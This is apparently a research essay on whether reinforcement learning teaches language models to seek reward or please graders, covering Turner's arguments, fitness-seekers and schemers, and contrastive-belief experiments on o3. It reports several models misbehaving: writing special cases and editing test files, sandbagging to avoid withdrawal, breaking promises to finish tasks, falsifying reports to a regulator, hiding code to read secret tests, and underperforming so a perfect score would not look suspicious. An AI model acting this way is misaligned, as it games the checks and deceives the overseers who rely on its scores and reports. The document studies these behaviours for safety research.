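| Programs that pass the tests | Writes a special case | May still write special cases | Probably leaves the score alone |
| A high score by any means | Writes a special case | Has no reason to write special cases | Edits the score |

Cheating on a faulty test rules out only the first row. The other two rows call for different remedies. If training has only made the model more likely to write special cases, correcting the tests and penalizing special cases should make them rarer. A model that pursues the score would stop cheating where it expected people to notice and continue where it didn't. For this reason, Cotra doubts that punishing the bad behaviour people discover would eliminate the rest.

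## How a language model could learn to pursue reward

Cotra's forecast depends on a model having a general aim of scoring well, as does Ringer's argument about a model that invents new ways to deceive its raters. The reinforcement account allows for such an aim. If reward strengthens whatever led to a high score, and thinking about the score sometimes leads to one, then reward will strengthen that thinking.

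### From knowing about graders to reasoning about them

The essay *Demand characteristics* takes its title from a problem in psychology. People in an experiment sometimes guess what the researchers hope to find and act accordingly. The essay's example, partly invented, is a student who plays a guard in the Stanford prison experiment of 1971. He has read the lead researcher's work, notices that the researchers get excited when he is cruel, and becomes crueler. Something similar could happen to a language model:

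1. In pretraining, the model reads about reward models, hidden tests and the checks that AI companies run. It learns what graders are without acquiring any wish to please them.
2. In reinforcement learning, some of its written reasoning uses this knowledge. Before writing a program, for example, it speculates about what the tests will check.
3. Some of these attempts score above average because the speculation was right.
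4. The update makes everything in those attempts more likely, including the speculation.
5. The same kind of reasoning helps with essays and mathematics problems, so training strengthens it there too.

By the last step, the model behaves as it does partly because it expects a good score. It could then be correct to say that the model wrote a special case because it expected that to pass, even though it did not want reward at the start. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking, whether the model values the score for itself or as a means to something else. They test for it by giving models opposite beliefs about what a grader rewards.

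The third step depends on the grader. *Demand characteristics* argues that if a grader rewarded exactly what the developers wanted, a model that studied the grader would gain nothing over one that studied the task. That seems too strong, because thinking about tests can also help a model do the task without cheating. A programmer who wonders what hidden tests will check may remember to handle an empty list. Training could therefore make a model think about graders constantly without ever rewarding it for cheating.

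The process would start slowly because, as in the coin calculation, the average update is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is now the probability of reasoning about the grader. That product is about 0.02 when p is 2% and 0.25 when p is 50%. If such reasoning always adds the same amount to the score, going from 2% to 4% takes about four times as many updates as going from 20% to 50%. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls such growth "rich-get-richer", because the strategies a model happens to try first can determine which one it ends up with.

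### Signs of this in o3

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post for OpenAI, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya followed the company's o3 model through part of the reinforcement learning that trained its abilities, before safety training began. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the scenario in the prompt.

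Metagaming became more common on difficult engineering tasks and on tests of whether the model would lie or break rules, although this training included no such tests. On those tests, the share of attempts in which the model wrote that someone might be testing its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. In a test about falsifying logs, metagaming increased steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The later model was also more likely to search its files for a grader.

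*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes prompts that gave a model an instruction and a hint that doing something else would earn reward. The model followed the hint more often as training went on. It also followed the hint when the prompt used "score" or "grade" instead of "reward", but not when the prompt used "cost" or "loss". The model therefore seems to have used a general concept of being scored well, as one would expect if it had learned the concept in pretraining.

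It is less clear that this reasoning spread because it earned reward. OpenAI observed very little successful cheating in training over this period, so the reasoning would have had to earn reward without cheating. *Demand characteristics* treats the growth as evidence that the reasoning was useful, and cites unusual words that became more common along with it, such as "overshadow", which rose from 0.00032 to 0.28 uses per 100 words. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya associate that word with garbled reasoning. Remarks about graders, like padding, could become common without having helped. Removing them from the reasoning and checking whether the scores fell would be a more convincing test.

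The research group EleutherAI trained other models on programming tasks with many versions of reinforcement learning. Its *Investigating reward hacking* reports that these models learned to exploit flawed tests very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. A model may know what a grader is but act on that knowledge too rarely for reward to reinforce the behavior.

### Turner's argument about timing

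In 2022, Turner argued that a system would start thinking about reward too late for those thoughts to matter much. He reasoned that for reward to become the system's main goal, training would probably have to strengthen thoughts about reward before other goals took hold. But early in training the system knows nothing about reward, so it has no such thoughts to strengthen. People seem to fit this pattern, since they come to value their friends and interests long before they learn about the brain's reward system.

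Turner withdrew this argument in December 2025. He had been picturing a robot that learns everything through reinforcement, and had not realized that language models begin reinforcement learning already knowing what reward is. He gives three reasons for now thinking reward optimization more likely:

- A model that already has the concept of reward can have thoughts about seeking it, and by the reasoning of his original essay, reward can strengthen those thoughts.
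- Pretraining teaches the stereotype that clever AIs are always after reward. A model that comes to think of itself as a clever AI may act the part. He calls this self-fulfilling misalignment.
- Shaping a model's aims has turned out to be much easier than he expected, so it would probably be easy to make a model put reward first. A developer could simply tell it to.

Turner also suggests a way to train a reward optimizer on purpose. The model would do tasks with an instruction to maximize reward, then train on the results with the instruction removed. Azarbal's group did something close to this when they trained a model on programs written without cheating, despite an instruction to pass the tests by any means.

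The ease of making a reward optimizer deliberately is only weak evidence that ordinary training will produce one by accident. The other two reasons both depend on pretraining, but they may need different remedies. Developers might weaken the stereotype by filtering stories about scheming AIs out of the pretraining data, but they could hardly filter out the idea of a grader, because human writing is full of exams, judges and software tests.

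Turner predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimizer. To refute this, a model would have to choose reward over the finished task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and try to influence the reward signal itself. A model that instructions or training examples had told to maximize reward wouldn't count. This standard is demanding enough to exclude a model that studies every grader it meets and writes whatever it expects to pass, but never tries to influence the reward signal. Most people would still say that such a model was trying to score well.

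### Different motives, the same score

Reward could strengthen a network's concern for its score but strengthen other motives more. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model as a way to compare these motives. It covers "cognitive patterns", which include any motives, habits or ways of reasoning that affect what the network does. Mallen and Shlegeris ask which patterns lead to actions in training that help those same patterns survive it.

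They answer with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. For a programming model faced with a faulty test, one path through such a graph might be:

1. The model writes a special case into its program.
2. The program passes the test.
3. The grader records a reward of 1.
4. The update strengthens the pattern that led to the special case.
5. The pattern still affects the model's behaviour after the company puts it to use.
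6. The model's work has lasting effects, which may include more power for the model.

A pattern can aim at almost any point on this path. Some models might have a collection of habits, each aimed at something near the start, such as writing special cases or flattering the user. Others might aim at the recorded reward. A third group, which Mallen calls schemers, would want some lasting effect and seek reward in order to survive training and bring that effect about. All of them would write the special case and get a 1. The grader checks only the program, so its scores can't favour one motive over another.

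The patchwork of habits can match the other motives only if it includes a suitable habit for everything that training rewards. A model that wants a high score or long-term power needs fewer habits, because it can work out what to do in each new case if it is capable enough.

### Fitness-seekers

Mallen extended the idea in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026). A pattern's fitness here is its success in being selected, meaning that it still shapes the model's behaviour once the model is in use. Fitness-seekers aim at that success or at a close cause of it, such as reward. Mallen argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also find the other aims plausible.

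A model might learn to pursue the return on its current action (the reward still to come) rather than the reward for the whole episode. These two aims lead to the same behaviour when the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, but they could lead to different behaviour when training gives several rewards along the way.

A model might also aim directly at being the one the company deploys. Clipping, which limits how much one batch can raise an action's probability, could favour this aim over a desire for reward. Suppose an advantage of 1 is enough to reach the limit. A safe option always gives an advantage of 1, while a gamble gives 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. The gamble has the higher average advantage, 5, but it produces only half as much reinforcement as the safe option. A pattern that aimed at its own survival would choose the safe option and gain more influence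 than one that aimed at reward.

These motives come apart more sharply if a high score would lead the company to withdraw the model.

| Motive | What it aims at | Response to a faulty test in training | Response if a high score means withdrawal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patchwork of habits | Many immediate results, such as a program with a special case | Writes the special case | Depends on its habits |
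| Reward-seeking for its own sake | A high score now | Writes the special case | Takes the high score |
| Seeking deployment | Being in use after training | Writes the special case | Gives up the score |
| Scheming | Lasting effects, such as power | Writes the special case | Gives up the score |

In one test, OpenAI told o3 that a high score on a set of questions would block its deployment. The model deliberately did badly in 1.7% of attempts at the end of its capabilities training, and the released version did so in 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the model did this at least partly out of concern about deployment or restrictions on its abilities. But it answered normally most of the time, so this is weak evidence of a stable goal.

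Mallen worries that if developers notice reward-seeking and train against it, they may end up with a model that wants to be deployed and so has a reason to hide its misbehaviour. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) claims that current models' misbehaviour, though still somewhat incoherent, increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. Its examples include hard-coding answers to tests and playing down problems. By the logic of the behavioral selection model, however, a patchwork of habits could also produce these.

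### What could decide between them

One advantage of a general motive is that many different tasks can strengthen it. Suppose that a model has three ways to approach each kind of task:

| Approach | How often the model uses it | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its ordinary method | 89% | 0.5 |
| A trick that works only on this kind of task | 10% | 0.8 |
| Reasoning about the grader | 1% | 0.7 |

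The overall average score is 0.532. If each approach has its own logit, the average update to that logit is proportional to how often the model uses the approach, multiplied by how far the approach's score is above the overall average. This gives 0.1 × 0.268 = 0.0268 for the trick and 0.01 × 0.168 = 0.00168 for reasoning about the grader. On one kind of task, the trick's logit therefore rises about 16 times as fast.

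But training on one kind of task strengthens only the trick for that kind. If the same logit controls reasoning about the grader in every kind of task, training on any of them raises it, and with more than 16 kinds it initially rises faster than the logit for any one trick. If the model began by reasoning about the grader in only 0.1% of attempts, this would take about 160 kinds.

Alex Meinke's *Physics of RL* finds a similar pattern in a mathematical toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be for it to prevail. Each tenfold drop in the starting frequency multiplies the required variety by roughly the same factor each time. This helps to answer Turner's point that varied training also selects for doing each of the tasks, because varied training divides that selection among many separate habits.

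Whether a language model learns to pursue reward this way depends on whether practice at one task carries over to others, as a comment on *Physics of RL* points out. A model that learned to guess what unit tests check might get no better at guessing what essay raters like. The same comment adds that some motives may improve faster than others, a possibility the behavioral selection model had left out. Reasoning about reward might work badly at first but help a model discover better strategies.

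Mallen also suggests that training would favour reward-seeking over scheming. A schemer needs some extra reasoning, roughly "score well only as long as it serves my larger aim." Training never rewards the model for acting on the exception, so the extra reasoning may gradually disappear, leaving a model that simply pursues a high score. This doesn't follow from the update formula alone. In the earlier example of a unit that determined whether to sort a list, the update made no change for an absent feature, and it might likewise leave an idle part of a large network unchanged. Something else would have to remove the extra reasoning, such as a penalty on large parameters or on long reasoning.

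Pretraining could even influence what kind of reward a model wants. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* points out that people usually write about an AI as one individual with one name. A model that learned this might want reward for all its copies, not only for the episode it is in. Training could counteract this, for example by rewarding one copy for reporting another's cheating. The post gives tentative personal estimates for near-future models, assuming they seek reward: a 55% chance that a model seeks it only in the current episode, a 25% chance that it also seeks it in other episodes and hides this aim to protect it from training, and a 20% chance that it seeks it in other episodes without hiding the aim.

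Developers' instructions also affect whether a model learns to pursue reward. If a prompt asks for a correct program but the tests reward code that special-cases them, a model that follows instructions will score worse than one that seeks reward. If the prompt permits special-casing, as in inoculation prompting, both models can get full marks. Mallen therefore doubts that fitness-seekers will necessarily appear, since a model with the intended motives might then survive training just as well.

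### Counting the possible motives

Some people argue that a model that scores well in training probably has a long-term aim its developers did not intend. They reason that a vast number of long-term aims would give a model a reason to score well, and its developers intended only a few of them.

The number of possible aims doesn't show how easily training can reach each one, and counting can support almost any conclusion, depending on what one counts. If training covered 20 kinds of task, and three different habits earned full reward on each, there would be about 3.5 billion (3²⁰) possible patchworks of habits. That wouldn't make a patchwork billions of times more likely than a single desire for reward.

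A sound version of the argument would need a theory of what networks learn easily. In the calculation about the coin, the sizes of the features alone determined which way a unit would later go. Nobody has comparable measurements for the motives of a large language model. Mallen uses the term "implicit priors" for the factors that determine which of several equally successful motives a network learns. The name is useful, but we can't tell from it which motives these priors favour.

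The behavioral selection model is most informative if training gets close to the highest possible reward, which may not happen. A language model whose habits already score fairly well might never try the reasoning that would get a higher reward. Under GRPO, once all its answers get the maximum reward, the rewards no longer change it, so it can keep whichever motive first led it to those answers.

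### Motives that change after training

Mallen has since said that the behavioral selection model leaves out an important factor, which is how a system's own reflection affects its aims. He thinks reflection might be the main cause of AI motivations. Much of what people want comes from culture rather than selection among their distant ancestors, and he expects AI systems to change in a similar way as they get better at remembering, communicating and controlling their own learning.

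A model that wants reward might lose that desire after some reflection. The desire gives clear guidance when a grader is about to score a program, but it is unclear what would satisfy it if the model controlled the grader completely. In *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen adds that short-term aims give a model little reason to preserve them. If a model can leave notes for later copies of itself but cares only about its present score, it has no reason to pass that aim on. If it also cares slightly about something long-term, it has a reason to write that down, and later copies that read the note may come to care about that goal more.

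## Tests of whether trained models pursue their grader

Models with different motives could write the same special case for a faulty test, so we can't tell which motive a model has just by watching it pass tests.

Reading the model's chain of thought seems more promising, since models often write about reward. But Turner lists four things a model could mean by "To get higher reward, I should do X":

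- It is using "reward" loosely, to mean doing well.
- It is repeating a pattern from pretraining, where AIs in the text reason about reward.
- It wants reward as a means to something else.
- It wants reward for its own sake.

People's remarks are ambiguous in the same way. A student who writes "to get full marks, I should show my working" may be describing a good answer, repeating a teacher's advice, hoping for a university place, or wanting the marks for their own sake. Only a model that wanted reward for its own sake would contradict Turner's 2022 prediction.

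A model can also act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested two checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 in settings designed to bring out reward-seeking. The checkpoints wrote about a grader in 30–32% of attempts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so they took some of those actions without writing about a grader. A model can also write at length about a grader and then ignore what the grader rewards.

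### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more direct test is to change what a model believes its grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changes. Højmark's group, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, measured reward-seeking this way.

The researchers used synthetic document finetuning to teach the model the grader's preferences. In this method, a language model writes thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook pages in which some claim is true, and the model under study then learns to predict their text, as in pretraining. In one invented script, for example, programs with list comprehensions pass 96% of a grader's quality checks. (A list comprehension builds a list in a single line of Python, where a for-loop takes several.) The documents describe what graders reward but not how AI models behave, so the model has no behaviour to copy. Describing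 the grader's preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but the model might not believe the description, or might suspect a test and do whatever it thinks the testers want.

The group first tried instilling one belief at a time, which didn't work. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that an invented EU law required list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law, so it wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that cared only about its users might copy a grader's preference because it assumed users shared it.

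The final method therefore sets the grader against a rival. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer for-loops, and another copy learns the opposite. The other rivals were OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, which the researchers expected to matter least. They also tested two other style choices, single or double quotation marks and whether a program handles errors or stops when one occurs. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about the rival.

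The measure is the grader gap:

grader gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f).

Here f is a feature such as comprehensions, ¬f is the alternative, G is the grader and D is the rival. One copy learned that the grader prefers f and the rival prefers ¬f, and R(G_f, D_¬f) is the share of its programs that have feature f. R(G_¬f, D_f) is the same share for the other copy, which learned the reverse.

The figures in this table are invented to show how the measure works:

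| Invented model | Comprehensions if the grader prefers them and users prefer loops | Comprehensions if users prefer them and the grader prefers loops | Grader gap, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly follows the grader | 80% | 35% | +45 |
| Mostly follows users | 35% | 80% | −45 |
| Likes comprehensions anyway | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The subtraction removes any preference the model already had for comprehensions. It also removes the effect of belief transfer, because a model that acted to please users would follow the documents about users.

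When the researchers average over several features, they use log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead of percentages. On this scale, the gap for the model in the top row is 1.39 − (−0.62), or about 2.0. A change of the same number of percentage points counts for more near 0% or 100%. A nine-point rise from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds by 11, while one from 50% to 59% multiplies them by only 1.44.

### Trying the method on models with known aims

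Nobody knows in advance what o3 pursues, so the researchers first tried the method on models whose aims they had chosen. They told gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public parameters, to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership in tasks where pleasing each required different behavior. They kept the attempts where it obeyed, had it rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing that party were its own aim, and trained a new model on the results.

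On short Python tasks, all three of the resulting models favoured the party they had learned to please. The grader-pleasing model favoured the grader over users by 81 points when the style in question was comprehensions. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader on average. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and the training to please users had been the least successful of the three. Their explanation is plausible, since the training did move the model towards users, but a test with a known answer is less reassuring when researchers have to explain away a wrong result.

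A more independent test used two models from Redwood Research, a safety research group. Redwood had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that rewarded any solution the tests accepted, and both models learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark's group compared each cheating model with its original on short Python tasks, using comprehensions as the feature and averaging over the three rivals. Redwood's training raised the grader gap from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

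The invented documents did not mention editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing test files would not lead a model to write more comprehensions when a grader favors them. The training seems to have strengthened something more general, at least in gpt-oss-120b. Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which fits Redwood's impression that it had learned less from the training.

When Højmark and colleagues asked the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, in an ordinary chat, which coding style users preferred, it gave no usable answer in 23 of 96 attempts. In those attempts, it tried to look up the answer in a code repository, on the web or in another source it couldn't reach. The researchers interpret this as a habit of searching for information about graders that had spread to a situation with nothing to find.

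### The grader gap during o3's training

The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning that trained o3's abilities, before any safety training. They made 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three matters of style, six pairs of parties and two directions of preference. The copies attempted 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, the gap in favour of the grader over each rival party grew between the early and late checkpoints. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed much less. If the model had only become more obedient to everyone in the documents, it should not have shifted towards the grader in particular.

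The rise was uneven across tasks. The researchers calculated the probability that the gap was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one:

| Tasks | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Programming exercises in an agentic setting | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Programming with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
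| Average of all 14 sets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A probability of 0.171 means that the gap probably shrank. The figures of 1.000 are less conclusive than they look, because the calculation covers only the chance variation among a model's attempts. It doesn't cover how the results might differ if o3 were trained again, and o3 was trained only once. Variation from repeating the document training probably matters less. Five repeats for one setting on a smaller model gave final rates between 82% and 86%, although the five sets of documents overlapped heavily.

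The rise may be because later checkpoints reasoned about the documents more often. On ten of the task sets, among the attempts with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned the documents' claims rose from about 1% to 11%. To allow for this, Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only attempts that recalled the claims correctly. The average gap still grew, but the check is weak because it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts on any of those ten sets.

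Also, thinking about the documents more may not be a rival explanation. The preferences the o3 checkpoints wrote about were almost always the grader's. A model that has learned to think about graders will naturally recall what it knows about them. The rise could therefore come from thinking about the grader more often, giving more weight to its preferences, or both. All of these fit the earlier account of how reinforcement learning could strengthen reasoning about graders.

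A different objection is that a model might follow the grader because it wants to write good code. In the invented documents, graders treat comprehensions as a sign of expertise, and a model could reasonably trust such a grader over a company's executives on programming style. A commenter under the forum version of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* makes the related point that it is odd for OpenAI's leadership to have a strict policy on quotation marks.

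The researchers asked an early and a late checkpoint to rate how realistic the documents were. The late one gave slightly lower ratings for all four parties, so there was no sign that it had come to doubt only the grader's rivals. The researchers also suggest setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which they have not yet done. This would help show whether the model follows graders because they grade it or because it sees them as experts on code.

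### Honesty that depended on the grader

Expertise in programming is a less convincing explanation when the model must choose between honesty and finishing a task. In a test called Broken Promises Coding, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish its work. To get the necessary permissions, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool, so it can finish only by breaking its promise.

One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse.

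| Checkpoint | Broke its promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The change of belief multiplied the late checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise by about 68, and the early checkpoint's by about 2. Loyalty to OpenAI can't explain this, because the late checkpoint went against the leadership's wishes in both cases. A similar difference appeared in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

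The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on the documents, so they did not make it dishonest. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. Perhaps it had already assumed that graders reward finished tasks, as most of its training probably did. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below where it started. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general.

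In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then considers admitting that it can't do the task, but reasons that the unit tests would fail if it did. It makes the promise and then breaks it. The researchers say they chose their transcripts by hand, so this one shows that such reasoning occurs but not how often.

These results are a problem for anyone who tests a model's honesty. If the model is honest because it expects the test to reward honesty, passing the test doesn't show how it will behave when it expects some other behavior to be rewarded.

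### What the grader gap leaves open

A large grader gap shows that a model acts on its beliefs about the grader, but not why it does so. The schemers and deployment-seekers that Redwood Research describes could follow the grader just as closely as a model that valued approval for its own sake.

The experiments also did not give the model access to its recorded score. They gave it beliefs about what a grader likes, and it adjusted its work accordingly. A model could do this consistently and still have no tendency to change the score itself.

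It is also unclear how far the results apply to models that people use. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, and the version OpenAI released went through more training. The commenter who questioned the policy on quotation marks would expect good safety training to make models put the leadership's preferences first. But safety training often uses graders too, so it could teach a model to behave well only for them. Results for the two unmodified models in the cheating comparison were mixed, with average gaps on comprehensions of 33 points for gpt-oss-120b and only 2 for Kimi K2.5.

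The researchers also stated the opposing preferences in the prompt, and these results are harder to reconcile with a steady rise during training. Both o3 checkpoints favoured the grader, but the late one did not do so consistently more than the early one. When the preferences were in the user's message, the gap between the grader and users rose from 56 points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the late one, while the gap between the grader and leadership fell from 50 to 48. When the preferences were in the system's or developer's instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. In five other tests of this kind, the early checkpoint seemed more reward-seeking in two, the late one in two, and they tied in the fifth.

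Højmark and colleagues conclude, with good reason, that prompts can reveal reward-seeking but can't measure how much of it there is. The late checkpoint was worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps however strongly it sought reward. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. When the preferences were in the user's message, GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model that had been through safety training, favoured the grader over its two rivals by 19 and 40 points. After the researchers added a short line that tends to make models think about being tested, those gaps became −9 and −5.

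But part of the case against the prompts is that they didn't show the rise that the researchers expected and the document method found. The researchers also say they had to revise the documents and the training recipe extensively before the document method worked reliably. It may be the better method despite this tuning, and the models with known aims provide some evidence that it is. The disagreement between the methods should still lower our confidence that reward-seeking rose steadily, but it casts little doubt on the finding that the models were reward-seeking at all.

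The document method depends on the model believing false claims, so it may not keep working. The researchers used other models to scan about 80,000 attempts for signs of doubt, then read the most suspicious ones themselves. They found one case, in which a cheating model raised the possibility that what it had learned about graders was a red herring. The scan could detect only doubts that a model wrote down. In the comments on *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers suggests that fake documents might stop working on more capable models, which would more easily detect that the claims conflict with their other knowledge. The group has published its documents, so others can repeat the experiment on existing models.

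### Signs of the grader inside a network

Researchers can also look for representations of the grader in a network's internal activity, without relying on the model's writing or its beliefs about invented preferences. Anthropic did this for two of its 2026 models and reported the results in their system cards, which describe each model's abilities and risks.

According to Højmark and colleagues, the card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a monitor that found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of a sample of training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written output mentioned grading. The card for Claude Fable 5 describes probes, which are simple detectors that used the network's activity to distinguish training environments that were easy to exploit from those that were not. This difference in activity grew during training.

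Anthropic also tried altering Fable 5's internal activity to weaken its representation of the grader while it worked. The model then earned less reward, so the representation affected what the model did and helped it score well. Ringer's argument that a model never sees its reward doesn't account for this kind of influence.

However, the effects were modest, and Anthropic calls them mostly superficial in passages of the same card quoted by the commenter who questioned the policy on quotation marks. Weakening the representation made the model less prone to habits of style and presentation that graders reward, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misbehaviour. Most of the awareness seemed to be a passive belief that someone would grade the work, although in some cases the model seemed to be trying to satisfy the grader. The representation was also less active when people used the model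 than in the training environments.

If Fable 5 had behaved well mainly to please a grader, we would expect it to have behaved noticeably worse when it thought about graders less. It didn't, which is some evidence against strong reward-seeking, though Anthropic may have suppressed only part of the relevant activity. The contrast with o3's honesty tests is hard to interpret because OpenAI and Apollo changed what o3 believed the grader wanted, while Anthropic made Fable 5 think less about having a grader.

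It is hard to infer a model's motive from its cheating. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model clearly had someone's judgement in mind. But it gave up part of its score, so a desire for the highest number doesn't explain its behavior well, unless it expected to lose the whole score if someone noticed.

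The other case comes from METR, an organization that tests AI models. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it found that the model had concealed code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a task's secret tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Knowing the contents of secret tests is equally useful to a model that wants a high score and one that only wants to pass the tests.

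### Tampering with the reward itself

Turner considers interference with the reward signal the most telling behaviour. In the best-known experiment on this, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model by gradual steps towards modifying its own reward function. Turner reports that the model did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

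Turner counts this as support for his prediction that trained systems won't mainly pursue the reward signal. It is fair evidence about that model, especially as the experiment was designed to encourage tampering. It is weaker evidence about models from 2026, which have had much more reinforcement learning. The model might also want reward but not notice the opportunity to tamper, or expect someone to catch it. Turner pointed out in December 2025 that there were no experimental data on models that choose actions for the sake of reward without tampering. The contrastive belief study supplied some seven months later.

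### Turner's two predictions

Turner has published two questions to test whether he is wrong, with rules for settling them. The first uses the demanding standard described earlier. A model must choose reward over the finished task more than 70% of the time and try to influence the reward signal, without instructions or examples telling it to maximize reward. The result must appear in a peer-reviewed paper, a technical report from a major laboratory or a credible replication.

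The late o3 checkpoint doesn't meet this standard. It broke its promise 87% of the time, but it did so to finish its task, which it believed the grader would reward, so the case doesn't separate reward from the finished task. An example from Højmark and colleagues comes closer. A user asks for a random odd number, and stray text in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones. A late o3 checkpoint reasoned about the grader and answered "4", choosing the reward over the task. But this is a single selected example, and the model changed only its answer, not how the reward was computed.

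Redwood's cheating models come closer to meeting the condition about influencing the reward signal, because the test files they learned to edit determined their reward. Turner might still call that specification gaming, since the distinction is as unclear here as it was with the overwritten timer. In any case, the rates are too low: in tests after the document training, the Kimi model edited the test file in 13% of attempts and the gpt-oss model in 2%. The gpt-oss model more often cheated by writing a special case into its program.

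As of October 2026, none of these results would prove Turner wrong on the first question. The odd-number task suggests a fairly easy way to test one of his conditions, since it completely separates the reward from the task. Researchers could build many varied tasks like it and count how often a model takes the reward, though they would have to make sure the model didn't identify them as tests.

His second question is about the cause. To settle it against him, a result must meet the first standard and also pass at least one of these checks:

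- Someone finds the same behaviour in a model whose pretraining text contained nothing about AI.
- The behaviour survives after researchers use a reliable method to remove the stereotype of the badly behaved AI.
- A credible analysis shows that reinforcement learning alone produced the behaviour, and not the model's imitation of what a misaligned AI would do.

The checks are needed because a model might seek reward only because its pretraining text says that AIs do. The study of o3 can't rule this out. All four checkpoints came from the same pretrained model, so the rise between them must have come from later training, but that training could have strengthened a stereotype the model had already learned. A model pretrained on no text about AI would be a better test.

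## Whether people make a need-based mistake about reward

Someone who says that a model acts to get a high score may be right about a model like the late o3 checkpoint, whose behaviour changed when its beliefs about the grader changed. But they could still be wrong about how the model came to behave that way. Research on how people misunderstand evolution helps here because it distinguishes good explanations that appeal to purpose from bad ones.

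### Explaining a trait by what it is for

The natural answer to "Why do we have a heart?" is "in order to pump blood". Philosophers call this a teleological explanation, one that explains a thing by what it is for. Science teachers often treat such answers as mistakes. Kampourakis (2020) argues in *Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education* that the answer can be good science, depending on how the speaker thinks the pumping led to the heart.

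He gives the example of green and brown beetles that live in brown surroundings. Some generations later, all the beetles are brown. People might explain this in three ways:

- **Design:** God or Nature wanted to preserve the beetles and turned the green ones brown.
- **Need:** The green beetles turned brown because they needed to hide.
- **Selection:** Birds ate the green beetles, while some of the brown ones survived and reproduced.

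Selection is the only sound explanation for the traits of living things. Concealment is a cause of the beetles' brown colour because it kept earlier brown beetles alive, but needing a trait doesn't produce it. Kampourakis describes a documentary in which orcas drowned a newborn grey whale by repeatedly pushing it under. Whales don't have gills, even though gills would have saved this one.

Kampourakis accepts design explanations for manufactured things but not for organisms. An aeroplane, for example, has wings in order to fly because engineers intended it to fly. He does not accept that either a machine or an organism has a feature because it needs it.

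Kelemen (2011), in *Teleological minds*, divides students' mistakes more finely. Some students mention only a function, and others mention a need but no mechanism, which she calls the basic need-based view. Elaborated need-based views add a mechanism, but the wrong one. The animal's own efforts change its body, or a personified Nature supplies what the animal lacks. All of these have counterparts for a language model that flatters its users:

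| Type of explanation | The giraffe's neck | The model's flattery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function only | Giraffes have long necks so that they can reach high food | The model flatters people so that they will approve of its answers |
| Basic need | Giraffes got long necks because they needed them to reach high food | The model learned to flatter because it wanted approval |
| Need and effort | Giraffes kept stretching for high leaves until their necks grew | The model kept trying to please people until it became a flatterer |
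| Need and design | Nature gave giraffes long necks so that they would survive | Training gave the model flattery because it needed approval |
| Selection | Longer-necked giraffes left more offspring | Flattering answers scored above average, so the updates made flattery more likely |

"It learned to flatter because it wanted approval" is a basic need-based explanation. It attributes a new trait to a want, without mentioning a score or an update. Kelemen points out that such explanations imply that a need can produce a trait by itself.

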